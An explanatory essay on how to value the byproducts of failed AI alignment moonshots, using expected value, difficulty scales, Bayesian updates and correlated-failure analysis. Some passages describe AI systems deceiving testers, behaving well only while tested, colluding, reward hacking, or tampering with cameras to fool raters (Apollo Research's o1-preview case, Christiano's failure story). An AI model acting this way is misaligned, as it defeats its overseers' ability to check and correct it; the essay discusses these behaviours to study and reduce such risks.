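# Byproduct value and the causes of failure in alignment moonshots

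## What a moonshot leaves behind when it falls short

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people want. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, used that definition in an October 2025 keynote, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*. Irving noted that it leaves open which people, on which subjects, and what counts as wanting. With current systems, developers can often notice a fault in a model's behavior and train it away. Researchers worry about systems so capable that people can no longer judge their work, and so powerful that a fault could kill a great many people or cause humans to lose control permanently.

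An alignment moonshot is a research agenda with a small chance of solving most of the alignment problem, whereas much alignment research aims at small improvements to existing techniques. Funders commonly use the term. The *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, a 2025 call for proposals from a large American funder, listed "New moonshots for aligning superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds human ability) among its research areas. Developers make such bets too. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the AI company Anthropic used the phrase "big, risky bet" to describe its effort to reverse engineer neural networks into algorithms that people can read.

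People who fund moonshots know that failure is likely. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it was open to supporting work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. Now called Coefficient Giving, it still expects some grants to achieve nothing and a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good.

### Expected value and the second term

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For alignment work, it can conveniently be measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk removed. Suppose a moonshot has a 2% chance of success, and success would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 30 points. If only success counts, the moonshot's expected value is 2% of 30 points, or 0.6 points.

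Supporters usually add a second term for the other 98% of cases, in which the agenda misses its goal but leaves something usable. If those leftovers take half a point off the risk on average, they add about 0.49 points to the expected reduction, almost as much as the breakthrough does. So nearly half of the case for this moonshot rests on a figure that is very easy to guess without evidence.

A byproduct is anything usable that an agenda leaves when it does not reach its main goal. It may be a tool, such as a program that automatically searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, or a method that later work builds on. For example, Anthropic says its researchers could not have developed Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, without earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the judging. RLHF was not a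 failed moonshot, but a failed one could leave a method that is useful in the same way. A byproduct can also be a dataset, such as a few thousand model answers that experts have marked as honest or misleading, on which other teams can test their techniques. It can be a finding, such as a proof that a whole family of approaches cannot work. Researchers' skills can be a byproduct too. *Announcing the Moonshot Alignment Program* invites applicants to a five-week research sprint in which they design and test alignment strategies. The sprint is very unlikely to produce a solution, but participants may leave able to do research that they could not do before.

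*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) makes the general argument for byproducts. Shimi would not bet on any current alignment proposal, but he thought the field was making progress because science often advances through ideas that are wrong in useful ways. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, for example, at first predicted observations less well than the system it replaced. Shimi also discussed the Alignment Research Center's work on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. He disagreed with how the Center stated the problem and with each proposed solution, but he valued the work because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they could not.

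The historical cases apply only in part. Astronomers had no deadline. The planets also did not change their behaviour while astronomers worked out better theories, so whatever Copernicus got right stayed right. Alignment researchers study systems that get more capable every year, and a tool that works on this year's model may not work on a much stronger one.

### One tool in two worlds

Whether a tool keeps working depends on facts that nobody yet knows and the researcher does not control, such as how hard alignment is or how much time there is. Irving and Lau call each way these facts could turn out a "world". They borrow the idea from Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist who in 1995 described five possible worlds with different prospects for cryptography, without claiming to know which is real. They propose two extreme worlds for alignment. In "Basinland" the problem is difficult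 but nothing is working against the researcher. Partial solutions add up, and a system that starts out close to good behaviour can be corrected the rest of the way. In "Adversaria" a capable system finds and exploits any gap between what people specified and what they meant, and a partial solution is dangerous because it creates a false sense of security.

A byproduct's value in a given world depends on two numbers. Its usefulness (u) is the chance that it does its job there, and its leverage (L) is how many percentage points it would take off that world's chance of catastrophe if it did.

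Suppose alignment is equally likely to be moderately hard or very hard, where "very hard" means that most known approaches fail on powerful systems. In the moderately hard world, the program that searches for prompts that make a model misbehave has an 80% chance of exposing the faults that matter. Exposing them would lower the risk by 5 points, so the program's expected value is 4 points. In the very hard world, a powerful model recognises the tests and behaves well until they are over, so the program exposes nothing and is worth nothing.

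The average of 2 points is misleading, because the true figure is 4 points in one world and 0 in the other.

A moonshot's failure is only weak evidence of a very hard world, because moonshots usually fail in moderately hard worlds too. For example, the moonshot that produced the program might have had a 10% chance of success in the moderately hard world and none in the very hard one. If the two worlds are equally likely, then out of 100 such moonshots, all 50 in the very hard world fail, and so do 45 of the 50 in the moderately hard world. Failure therefore raises the probability of the very hard world only from 50% to about 53%, and lowers the average value of the program from 2 points to 1.9.

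The value of a failed program can depend heavily on the failure cause, the fact that explains why the agenda missed its main goal. If the cause was that alignment is very hard, the program is worth nothing. If the cause was that the lead researcher fell ill, the odds that alignment is very hard stay even, and the program keeps its average value of 2 points.

Researchers disagree about which world is more likely. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and that David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because its models were not yet really superhuman.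 All three were looking at much the same evidence, which comes from models that people can still check and is a poor guide to models too advanced for people to check.

### Worth least, or worth most

When an agenda fails because alignment is very hard, careful people have opposing intuitions about how much its byproducts are worth.

One view is that a moonshot's byproducts are worth least when it fails, because whatever defeated the agenda will also defeat its tools. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) sets out a ten-level scale of difficulty and names the technique that would be sufficient at each level. RLHF is enough at level 2, while at level 6 overseers need advanced tools for looking inside the model. From level 8 upwards, a system's abilities jump suddenly and the techniques that worked on weaker systems stop working, so the incremental progress that a failed agenda mostly leaves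 behind does not transfer to stronger systems.

The byproducts could even do harm. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a software executive who pays developers whenever fewer error messages reach the manager's dashboard. The developers soon stop reporting errors. The dashboard looks better, but the software gets worse because nobody sees the problems that need fixing. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way, since it rewards a model for behaviour that looks good to a human judge. A program that searches for misbehaviour can cause the same problem if developers train the model until the program finds nothing. In a very hard world, the clean result may persuade them to release a dangerous system, which would leave them worse off than if they had no such program.

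The second intuition is that byproducts are worth most in a very hard world, because help is scarce there. Wentworth also made the best-known argument for this one. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. If that loop works for alignment, he reasons, humanity probably survives whatever any one researcher does. The danger is therefore concentrated in worlds where the loop breaks, so anyone who wants to reduce it should mostly work on those. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* starts from a similar premise, that the future worlds where the company's alignment research matters are those with substantial catastrophic risk.

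Findings further support this intuition, because they may survive a failure that makes a tool useless. Irving and Lau argue that if alignment is fundamentally hard and researchers have evidence of it, governments and developers can use that evidence to decide what to deploy and how much time to allow. Anthropic makes a similar point about its most pessimistic scenario, in which the failure of its safety techniques would itself be a key sign that the problem cannot be solved, and the company's job would be to sound the alarm. An agenda that demonstrably fails for this reason has produced evidence that a successful one could not have.

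The two sides are mostly talking about different numbers. People who hold the first intuition expect usefulness to collapse, while people who hold the second expect leverage to rise, and both can be right. In the two-world sketch, suppose that hardly anything else works in the very hard world, so that a working search program would lower the risk by 20 points there, against 5 in the moderately hard world. In the very hard world, the byproduct is still worth nothing if its usefulness is zero, but it is worth 4 points at 20% usefulness, the same as in the easier world, and 6 points at 30%. The disagreement is therefore about whether usefulness falls faster than leverage rises, which will differ from one byproduct to the next.

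Some people doubt that leverage rises at all. Anthropic expects safety research to have its largest effect in intermediate scenarios, where catastrophe is possible and a serious effort can prevent it, and to do little to reduce the risk in pessimistic ones. Part of the apparent disagreement with Wentworth is a matter of definition. Research may do little in a pessimistic scenario because nothing works there, which concerns usefulness, or because even a working technique would leave the risk high, which concerns leverage. An estimate has to treat usefulness and leverage separately.

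Estimating a byproduct's value therefore takes three judgements for each cause of failure: how likely the cause is, whether the byproduct still works if it occurs, and how much a working byproduct would matter in that case. The estimate is the product of the three, summed over the causes.

### An invented agenda

Suppose a team wants to train AI systems so that the reasons a system states for an action are always the ones that produced it. If this worked on powerful systems, overseers could ask a system what it was planning and believe the answer, which would solve most of the alignment problem. The team puts its chance of success at 5%. Along the way it has built a detector that compares a model's stated reasons with its behaviour and flags mismatches. The detector works well on current models, and this is the byproduct the team mentions when a funder asks what the money will buy if the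 agenda fails.

The moonshot can fail in four ways. Its central idea may be wrong, if models do not have reasons in any form that training can tie to words. The team may run out of money or lose the people it depends on. Powerful AI may arrive while the work is half finished. Or alignment may be very hard, and powerful systems may learn to give false reasons that pass every check anyone can devise. The two intuitions conflict most in this fourth case, because the detector is one of those checks.

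## Listing the causes of failure and giving each a probability

The first judgement is how likely each cause of failure is. The team with the detector worried about four causes, but a fuller list has seven. A funder who knows what to look for can often tell them apart.

### Seven ways to fall short

The most ordinary cause is a flaw in the agenda's idea. For example, a team might train a series of models to state their true reasons and find that the stated reasons still don't match the true ones however much data it adds, while other groups' techniques keep working on the same models. Occasionally researchers can prove that an approach is a dead end. Mathematicians have spent more than fifty years on P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. According to *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), they have ruled out three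 lines of attack, while others remain open.

An agenda can also run out of time, meaning that its results were still improving when developers deployed powerful AI. The same writer fears this for alignment research as a whole. He guesses that the field has done 10–20% of the work, assumes that it has perhaps 5 to 20 years left, and concludes that it is not on track. His guess is rough because he used chatbots to estimate the work done so far, and their answers ranged from about 3,600 to 27,000 person-years. Supporters of any unfinished agenda can say that it only needed more time, so a funder should ask whether the method was improving on the strongest models available or only on weak ones.

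Losing money or staff is the easiest cause to see, but it often results from another cause. A funder may stop paying because the results were poor, in which case the flaw in the idea is the better explanation. A departure like Garriga-Alonso's is mostly evidence of how difficult the researcher thought alignment was.

A method can work and still go unused because it costs too much. If the team's training made models honest but doubled the cost of running them, other researchers might cite the work without any developer adopting it. According to *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, the costs of making progress and of checking it both rise steeply with the difficulty of alignment, until most institutions cannot afford a thorough job. This cause of failure would therefore be more common if alignment is harder. A reader of that essay pointed out in its comments that automation might hold the cost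 down. Constitutional AI, for example, is more complex than RLHF but may take little more human effort, because a model supplies the feedback.

A project can fail because developers switch to a different kind of AI. Until late 2022, much alignment writing concerned abstract systems, or systems that learn entirely by trial and error, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. One worry was that nobody could write human values down as a formula for such a system to maximise. Large language models pick up a good understanding of human values from their training text, which removed most of that worry. A team that had spent those years on the formula would have missed its goal even if its mathematics was sound. The team with the detector would also miss its goal if powerful systems stopped giving reasons in words, because the detector would have nothing to compare with their behaviour.

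An agenda can also miss its goal because it becomes unnecessary, which would happen if RLHF and similar, less ambitious methods kept even very powerful systems honest. Garriga-Alonso defends roughly this view in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, where he calls current AI systems "really nice and somewhat naive". He is fairly convinced, though not fully, that developers are already getting AI systems to try to do what people intend. People easily leave this cause off the list because it is good news.

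The remaining cause is that alignment is very hard. If so, unrelated techniques fail too, and they fail more often as systems become more capable. People are also most likely to miss this cause. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A team whose ordinary methods work well cannot yet know whether those methods are enough or whether the hard problems just haven't appeared yet.

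### Two scales of difficulty

Estimating the probability that alignment is very hard requires first deciding what counts as very hard. Two published scales help with this.

Anthropic's 2023 scale has three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and the effects of automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, a serious effort can prevent catastrophe. At the easier end of this scenario, developers can make progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI, while at the harder end the most promising approach is mechanistic interpretability, which means reverse engineering neural networks. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

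Anthropic gives itself a different role in each scenario. In the intermediate scenario, it would identify risks and spread safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic scenario, it would sound the alarm to bring the world's institutions together to stop anyone from developing dangerous AI. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, the collective effort might instead go into safety research while AI progress is halted.

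The ten-level scale comes from *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023). Martin began with an informal scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which has five marks: trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. He replaced these comparisons with the techniques that would suffice to align an AI system powerful enough to transform society.

| Level | What would be enough | Why easier methods fall short |
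|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training with sensible goals | |
| 2 | RLHF | Simple instructions miss unusual cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback is too sparse to cover every case |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge alone | A system that gets perfect ratings from people has probably learned to deceive them |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that AI research assistants help to improve | People cannot design good enough oversight without help |
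| 6 | Oversight that also examines the model's internal workings | Systems deceive even when feedback on their behaviour is perfect |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Systems change their internal processes to escape detection |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise | Dangerous behaviour appears too fast, or only after deployment |
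| 9 | A new kind of AI to replace deep learning | No change to deep learning systems makes them safe |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Martin calls the order his own attempt and invites corrections. The steps are unequal, and he suspects large jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

The very hard world in the running example corresponds to levels 8 to 10, where feedback of any kind fails. It is broader than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, which resembles level 10. Level 7 is borderline because all the techniques from levels 2 to 6 fail there, but researchers can still contain the systems and learn from them.

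### Probabilities that people have published

Neither Anthropic nor Martin attached probabilities to these scales. If the probability is spread evenly over a scale's steps, the probability that alignment is very hard depends on how many steps the scale has. An even spread gives 33% to the pessimistic one of Anthropic's three scenarios. It gives 30% to levels 8 to 10 of Martin's ten, or 40% if level 7 also counts as very hard. On Olah's scale of five marks, it gives P versus NP and impossible a total of 40%.

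*How difficult is AI Alignment?* includes a graph of four example views, also without numbers. One, typical of the stated views of many AI companies, has most of the probability on the easy levels and a little on the extremely hard ones. Another, common among people who want to pause AI development, has most of it on the hard levels. A third has a peak at each end, so people who hold it think the problem is probably either fairly easy or extremely hard.

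In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, reports how likely he had estimated a catastrophic problem to be from each of three sources at the start of 2024. He gave 5–10% to training on text alone and 10–15% to later training that accidentally selects a harmful persona. He gave 20–25% to training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which can reward a model for acquiring resources and power. By late 2025 he had cut the first figure to 1–5% because much larger models had not shown the problem. The last source still worried him most, and developers had not yet done much training of that kind.

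Hubinger's percentages are chances of catastrophe from particular sources, so they do not add up to the chance that alignment is very hard. He gave no number for difficulty itself. He wrote that it remained very possible that alignment was a problem on the scale of the Apollo program and that little evidence so far ruled this out. He was somewhat sceptical that it was as hard as P versus NP.

Other public figures also mostly estimate risk. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks political will and heavy investment could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Greenblatt adds that the risk depends heavily on how much people try, so two people who agree about the difficulty can give very different risks. Dalrymple's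 lowered estimate of 5–8% is better evidence of how difficult he thinks the problem is, because he assumed no further progress on alignment.

The 2026 essay *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* measures difficulty in person-years. Its writer estimates that steam engine safety took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry took more than 3 million up to the end of Apollo. He compares how far along each field was after as much work as AI safety has had, and concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo, unless it needs a fundamentally new idea that money and staff cannot produce. He doubts that it does but cannot disprove it, and he gives the possibility no probability.

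Nobody can look up the probability of a very hard world. The running example uses 24%, which is a little below the probabilities that even spreads give and well above zero.

### How much a failure reveals

The 24% is a prior, the probability before any news about the agenda. Bayes' rule gives the probability after the news. It multiplies the prior of each possibility by how likely the news would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

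The team put its chance of success at 5%. Suppose that this is an average of 1% in a very hard world and 6.3% in all other worlds. Out of 10,000 agendas like this one, 2,400 are in very hard worlds, and 2,376 of those fail. The other 7,600 are in easier worlds, and about 7,121 of those fail. Very hard worlds therefore account for 2,376 of about 9,497 failures, or 25%:

P(very hard | failure) = (0.24 × 0.99) / (0.24 × 0.99 + 0.76 × 0.937) ≈ 0.25

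The agenda's failure raises the probability of a very hard world only slightly from 24%, because failure was almost as likely in the easier worlds (93.7%) as in the very hard ones (99%). Even if success were impossible in a very hard world, the agenda's failure would raise that probability only to 25.2%.

A failure is more informative when people had good reason to expect success. Suppose a method has a 60% chance of working in easier worlds and a 1% chance in very hard ones. Its failure would raise the probability of a very hard world from 24% to 44%. This is why Anthropic can treat the failure of its safety techniques as a key sign of an insoluble problem. Several failed long shots can also be informative together. If ten moonshots with the same low odds all failed independently, the probability would rise to about 35%. It would rise less if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

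The way an agenda fails can reveal much more than the fact that it failed. Researchers sometimes plant a fault in a model on purpose so that they can test whether their tools find it, and Hubinger recommends more of this work because the researchers know the right answer in advance. The team could train a series of larger and larger models to give false reasons. Suppose the detector catches the small models and misses the large ones, and other teams' tools miss them too. If this pattern would appear in 60% of very hard worlds and 10% of the others, seeing it raises the probability of a very hard world from 24% to 65%:

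(0.24 × 0.60) / (0.24 × 0.60 + 0.76 × 0.10) ≈ 0.65

The sign is six times as likely in a very hard world as in other worlds, whereas failure was only about 1.06 times as likely. The larger this ratio, the more an observation raises the probability that the world is very hard.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests signs of how hard alignment is. Evidence that it is harder would include persistent trouble with deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success. If methods kept reducing these faults as models grew, that would be evidence that alignment is easier. She gives no rates, so a funder would have to estimate how often each sign would appear in either case.

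Some alarming results barely change the odds. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, instructed OpenAI's o1-preview to put a given goal above everything else. In one test, the model reasoned that it should choose the answer that would get it deployed and pursue its goal afterwards. This is weak evidence about how hard alignment is, because the testers set out to produce such behaviour and left out many ordinary safeguards. The same thing could easily happen if alignment were only moderately hard. Hubinger makes a similar point about cases that arose without such prompting, which were an easy version of the problem because the models wrote their bad reasoning down where people could read it.

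If the detector and the other tools catch the large models as reliably as the small ones, the same rates lower the probability of a very hard world from 24% to 12%. This assumes that the test would show the sign in 60% of very hard worlds. At levels 8 to 10, weaker systems are a poor guide to stronger ones, so the sign might appear in only 20% of those worlds before it is too late. In that case, not seeing the sign would lower the probability only to 22%.

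### Failing in a hard world and failing because of it

An agenda can fail in a very hard world for reasons other than the difficulty. If 100 teams in very hard worlds pursue the same agenda, each with a 1% chance of success, 99 fail. But about 94 of those would have failed in an easier world too, because the idea was flawed or the money ran out. The difficulty changed the outcome for only about five teams.

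A historian writing about one of those 94 teams would name the flaw or the lost grant as the cause of failure, but a funder valuing the detector cares that the failure happened in a very hard world. If powerful systems can fool every check, they will fool the detector, whatever stopped the team that built it.

The running example therefore counts difficulty as the cause of every failure in a very hard world. This convention keeps the causes from overlapping, so their probabilities add up to 100%, and lets the Bayes calculation give the probability of the fourth cause directly. But it also overstates how often difficulty is the real explanation.

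### The numbers for the example

Given that the agenda failed, the example uses these probabilities:

- **Agenda-specific flaw:** 40%
- **Time ran out:** 25%
- **Alignment very hard:** 25%
- **Simpler methods sufficed:** 10%

The 40% includes failures caused by losing money or staff, or by the method costing too much, because these also make the agenda fail without affecting other techniques. The example leaves out the possibility that developers switch to a very different kind of AI, and it assumes that powerful systems will still give reasons in words.

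All these numbers are invented, including the 24% prior and the chances of success behind it. A reader who shares Garriga-Alonso's view would give simpler methods far more than 10%. A long shot's failure is such weak evidence that any error in the prior carries over almost unchanged into the result. With a prior of 50%, the same calculation would give the very hard world a probability of 51% after the failure.

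## Judging whether a byproduct still works under each cause

The next step is to judge how likely the byproduct is to do its job under each cause of failure. A good record on current models is not enough evidence, because some causes only take effect in stronger systems.

### The shared-condition test

An agenda depends on conditions that its researchers do not control, and it fails when one of them does not hold. To judge a byproduct, a funder can identify which condition failed and ask whether the byproduct also depends on it. If it does, the cause is shared, and the byproduct probably fails too. If it doesn't, the cause is agenda-specific and does not make the byproduct less reliable, though the byproduct may still have faults of its own.

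Suppose the team in the running example leaves three byproducts: the detector, a dataset of 5,000 answers that experts have marked as honest or misleading, and a set of small models that the team trained to give false reasons. Anyone can use these models to check whether a tool catches false reasons.

If the agenda failed because its central idea was wrong, then models don't have reasons in a form that training can tie to words. The dataset would still work, because the experts compared each answer with the facts. The small models would too, because the team knows which false reasons it planted. The detector can work even if training never makes stated reasons fully true, but only if a model's reasons usually predict its behaviour. Otherwise it would flag nearly every answer.

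If alignment is very hard, the missing condition is people's ability to check a system more capable than they are. The detector is such a check, so it needs this condition directly. The dataset needs it too, because experts could mark the answers of today's models by knowing the subject better than the models did, and a tool trained on those answers learns what clumsy deception looks like. The small models no longer show that a tool is safe to rely on, because a tool that catches all of them may still miss a powerful system. But if the team trains larger models in the same way and the tools start to miss them, those failures are a warning. The small models are therefore the only one of the three byproducts with an obvious use if alignment is very hard.

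The test's result depends on how broadly the funder names the condition. If the condition is "alignment is manageable", nearly every tool needs it and so fails the test. If it is "this training run doesn't crash", no tool needs it, so none fails. A useful condition is the narrowest one that would have let the agenda succeed. The funder can then check that condition against other groups' results. If techniques that need it keep working on the same models, its absence can't have caused the agenda to fail.

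### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply similar reasoning to whole alignment techniques. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes are specific to one family of techniques. Debate, for example, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, fails if people are as easy to persuade of falsehoods as of truths. Others are general and can defeat techniques that have little in common technically. Dung and Mai concentrate on seven general ones:

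- Developers cannot or will not pay the extra cost of a safe system.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Systems start pretending to be aligned early in their development.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Something sets off "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
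- Systems generalise dangerously from their alignment training, for example by behaving well only in situations that resemble it.

They apply these to seven techniques, including RLHF, debate and AI feedback (the method behind Constitutional AI). In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will outperform it. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with a concept such as honesty. Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

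The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts. "Yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure.

| Technique | Extra cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
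| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are all prone to five of the seven failure modes and differ only on collusion, which RLHF avoids because people give the ratings. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to a shared training process. Each technique adjusts a model that has already learned most of its abilities from text, and each relies on outputs being easier to check than to produce. A developer who combines these three cheap techniques therefore gets much less protection than the number of layers suggests.

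Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but both are expensive. For developers who won't pay that much, Dung and Mai suggest combining debate with representation engineering, because each avoids most of the other's failure modes. In their table, though, every technique except Scientist AI is prone to dangerous generalisation, including debate and representation engineering.

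The table and the text disagree in three places. The discussion describes representation engineering as prone only to early deception, while the table and the detailed analysis add dangerous generalisation. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The text counts extreme capability as a failure mode for Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear. The disagreement matters most for iterated amplification, which has two failure modes in the table and four in the text.

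Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They reasoned from the literature and ran no experiments. The table leaves out how likely each condition is. A technique with one very likely failure mode could be worse than one with five unlikely ones.

Their verdicts concern whole techniques, and a byproduct may need less to work than the technique it came from. For example, a Scientist AI agenda might fail because developers refuse to replace their best systems with a less capable one. But developers could still use the design as a guardrail that checks another system's actions, since that wouldn't require giving up their best systems.

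Dung and Mai set aside methods that monitor a finished system, such as the detector, but their list still applies to it. The detector needs few resources, so resource use is not a problem. It does depend on capabilities growing gradually, on false reasons being easier to spot than to invent, and on systems not being skilled at deception. If an AI model does the comparing, it also depends on the two models not colluding. In a world where alignment is very hard, most of these conditions would probably fail together.

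### Several byproducts at once

Supporters of a moonshot often list several byproducts and expect at least one to survive. A longer list helps less if the items fail for the same reasons. In Dung and Mai's example, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

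Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. Some critical systems, such as railway signalling, run several programs written by separate teams so that one team's mistake does not disable the whole system. The method relies on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers wrote 27 versions of a missile-launch program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence with high confidence, as Bishop (1995) recounts in *Review of Software Design Diversity*. Critics objected that the programmers were students. Pairs of versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, though far less often than a single version failed, according to Salako and Strigini (2013) in *When does 'Diversity' in Development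 Reduce Common Failures*.

Two researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, showed why this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others for every programmer, so separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. If two programs fail independently on any given input, and both come from the same kind of development process, then:

P(both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

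The variance measures how unevenly the failures are spread across inputs. If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and the programs fail independently. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

This formula also works with worlds in place of inputs. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a world in which every safeguard fails. In all other worlds, each safeguard fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which makes its overall failure rate 10%. Two of these safeguards fail together 5.3% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were fully independent. All ten fail together 5% of the time, which is 500 million times the rate under full independence. Almost all of that risk comes from the world in which every safeguard fails, so adding ten more of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

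Testing can hide this problem. Bishop describes an experiment with reactor shutdown programs in which 12 of 104 faults came from the specification that all the teams used. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, and 10 of them came from the specification, so the tests had removed most of the individual mistakes but few of the shared ones. Tests on current models could do the same to safety tools, because people fix the faults that show up and miss those that only a stronger system would reveal.

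Using different methods can make failures less alike, because inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another, as Littlewood and Miller pointed out. Bishop describes an extreme case involving two reactor protection programs with faults in similar functions. One program's wrong outputs were always 1 and the other's were always 0, so they were never wrong at the same time. Dung and Mai think alignment research should often favour a technique that fails for unusual reasons over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. For the same reason, a funder might prefer a mediocre byproduct with unusual dependencies to a second good detector.

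Many byproducts contain a language model, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. On one set of tests, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than the 12.7% expected from random guessing. More accurate models also agreed more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises, and that a model acting as judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself.

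A vote among several models may therefore do little to correct their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong usually picked the same wrong answer. None of these tests involved a model that was trying to deceive anyone. If the detector uses a language model to compare reasons with behaviour, it could miss some false reasons simply because it makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

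The problem grows when AI systems do the research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If the papers are independent, the successor is probably safe. But if all ten assume the same wrong theory of how AI systems behave, the risk is much higher. They add that the shared assumption may become false suddenly. If the successor learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

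People share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues mention biases common to human reviewers, and Salako and Strigini note that separate software teams often have similar educations or use the same reference books. But AI agents may also share weights, training data and training methods. If a moonshot uses many copies of one model to produce twenty tools and papers, it may leave far fewer than twenty independent byproducts.

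### Byproducts that hold up when alignment is very hard

Some byproducts are useful even if people can't control powerful systems. The clearest example is evidence that alignment is hard, such as a record of the detector missing more false reasons as models grow. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, says humans may not be able to align superintelligence even with the help of AI researchers as good as the best human ones. He thinks alignment research would still matter in that case, because it could show people that they were in that situation and motivate a response.

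Anthropic's role in its pessimistic scenario is to sound the alarm, and that depends on evidence like this. The evidence works if it correctly shows that alignment is very hard while there is still time to respond, whether or not anyone does.

Theoretical work can leave a more precise kind of evidence. *My research methodology* (2021) describes how Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, looks for a way to train an AI system that does not strategically deceive him or resist his attempts to correct it. He proposes a training method, then tries to think of any plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives him or resists correction. If he finds one, he improves or replaces the method and starts again.

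One of Christiano's examples is an AI that watches the world through cameras. It predicts the video that each of its plans would lead to, people rate the videos, and it carries out the plan with the best rating. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do, so it finds a way to gain influence that they cannot see. It uses that influence to tamper with the cameras, which then show the raters a good outcome that isn't real. AI assistants could point out consequences that the raters had missed. But the AI might know things that never appear on camera, such as what code a computer is running, and hold that knowledge in a form that nobody can break into pieces for the assistants to check.

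Christiano gave his search a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible story of failure. If it fails, he expects to be left with "hard cases", simple situations in which he can see no way to avoid deception. He calls a hard case that comes with an explanation of what causes the problem "a really great consolation prize". He would also count a general account of why alignment might be impossible as a kind of victory.

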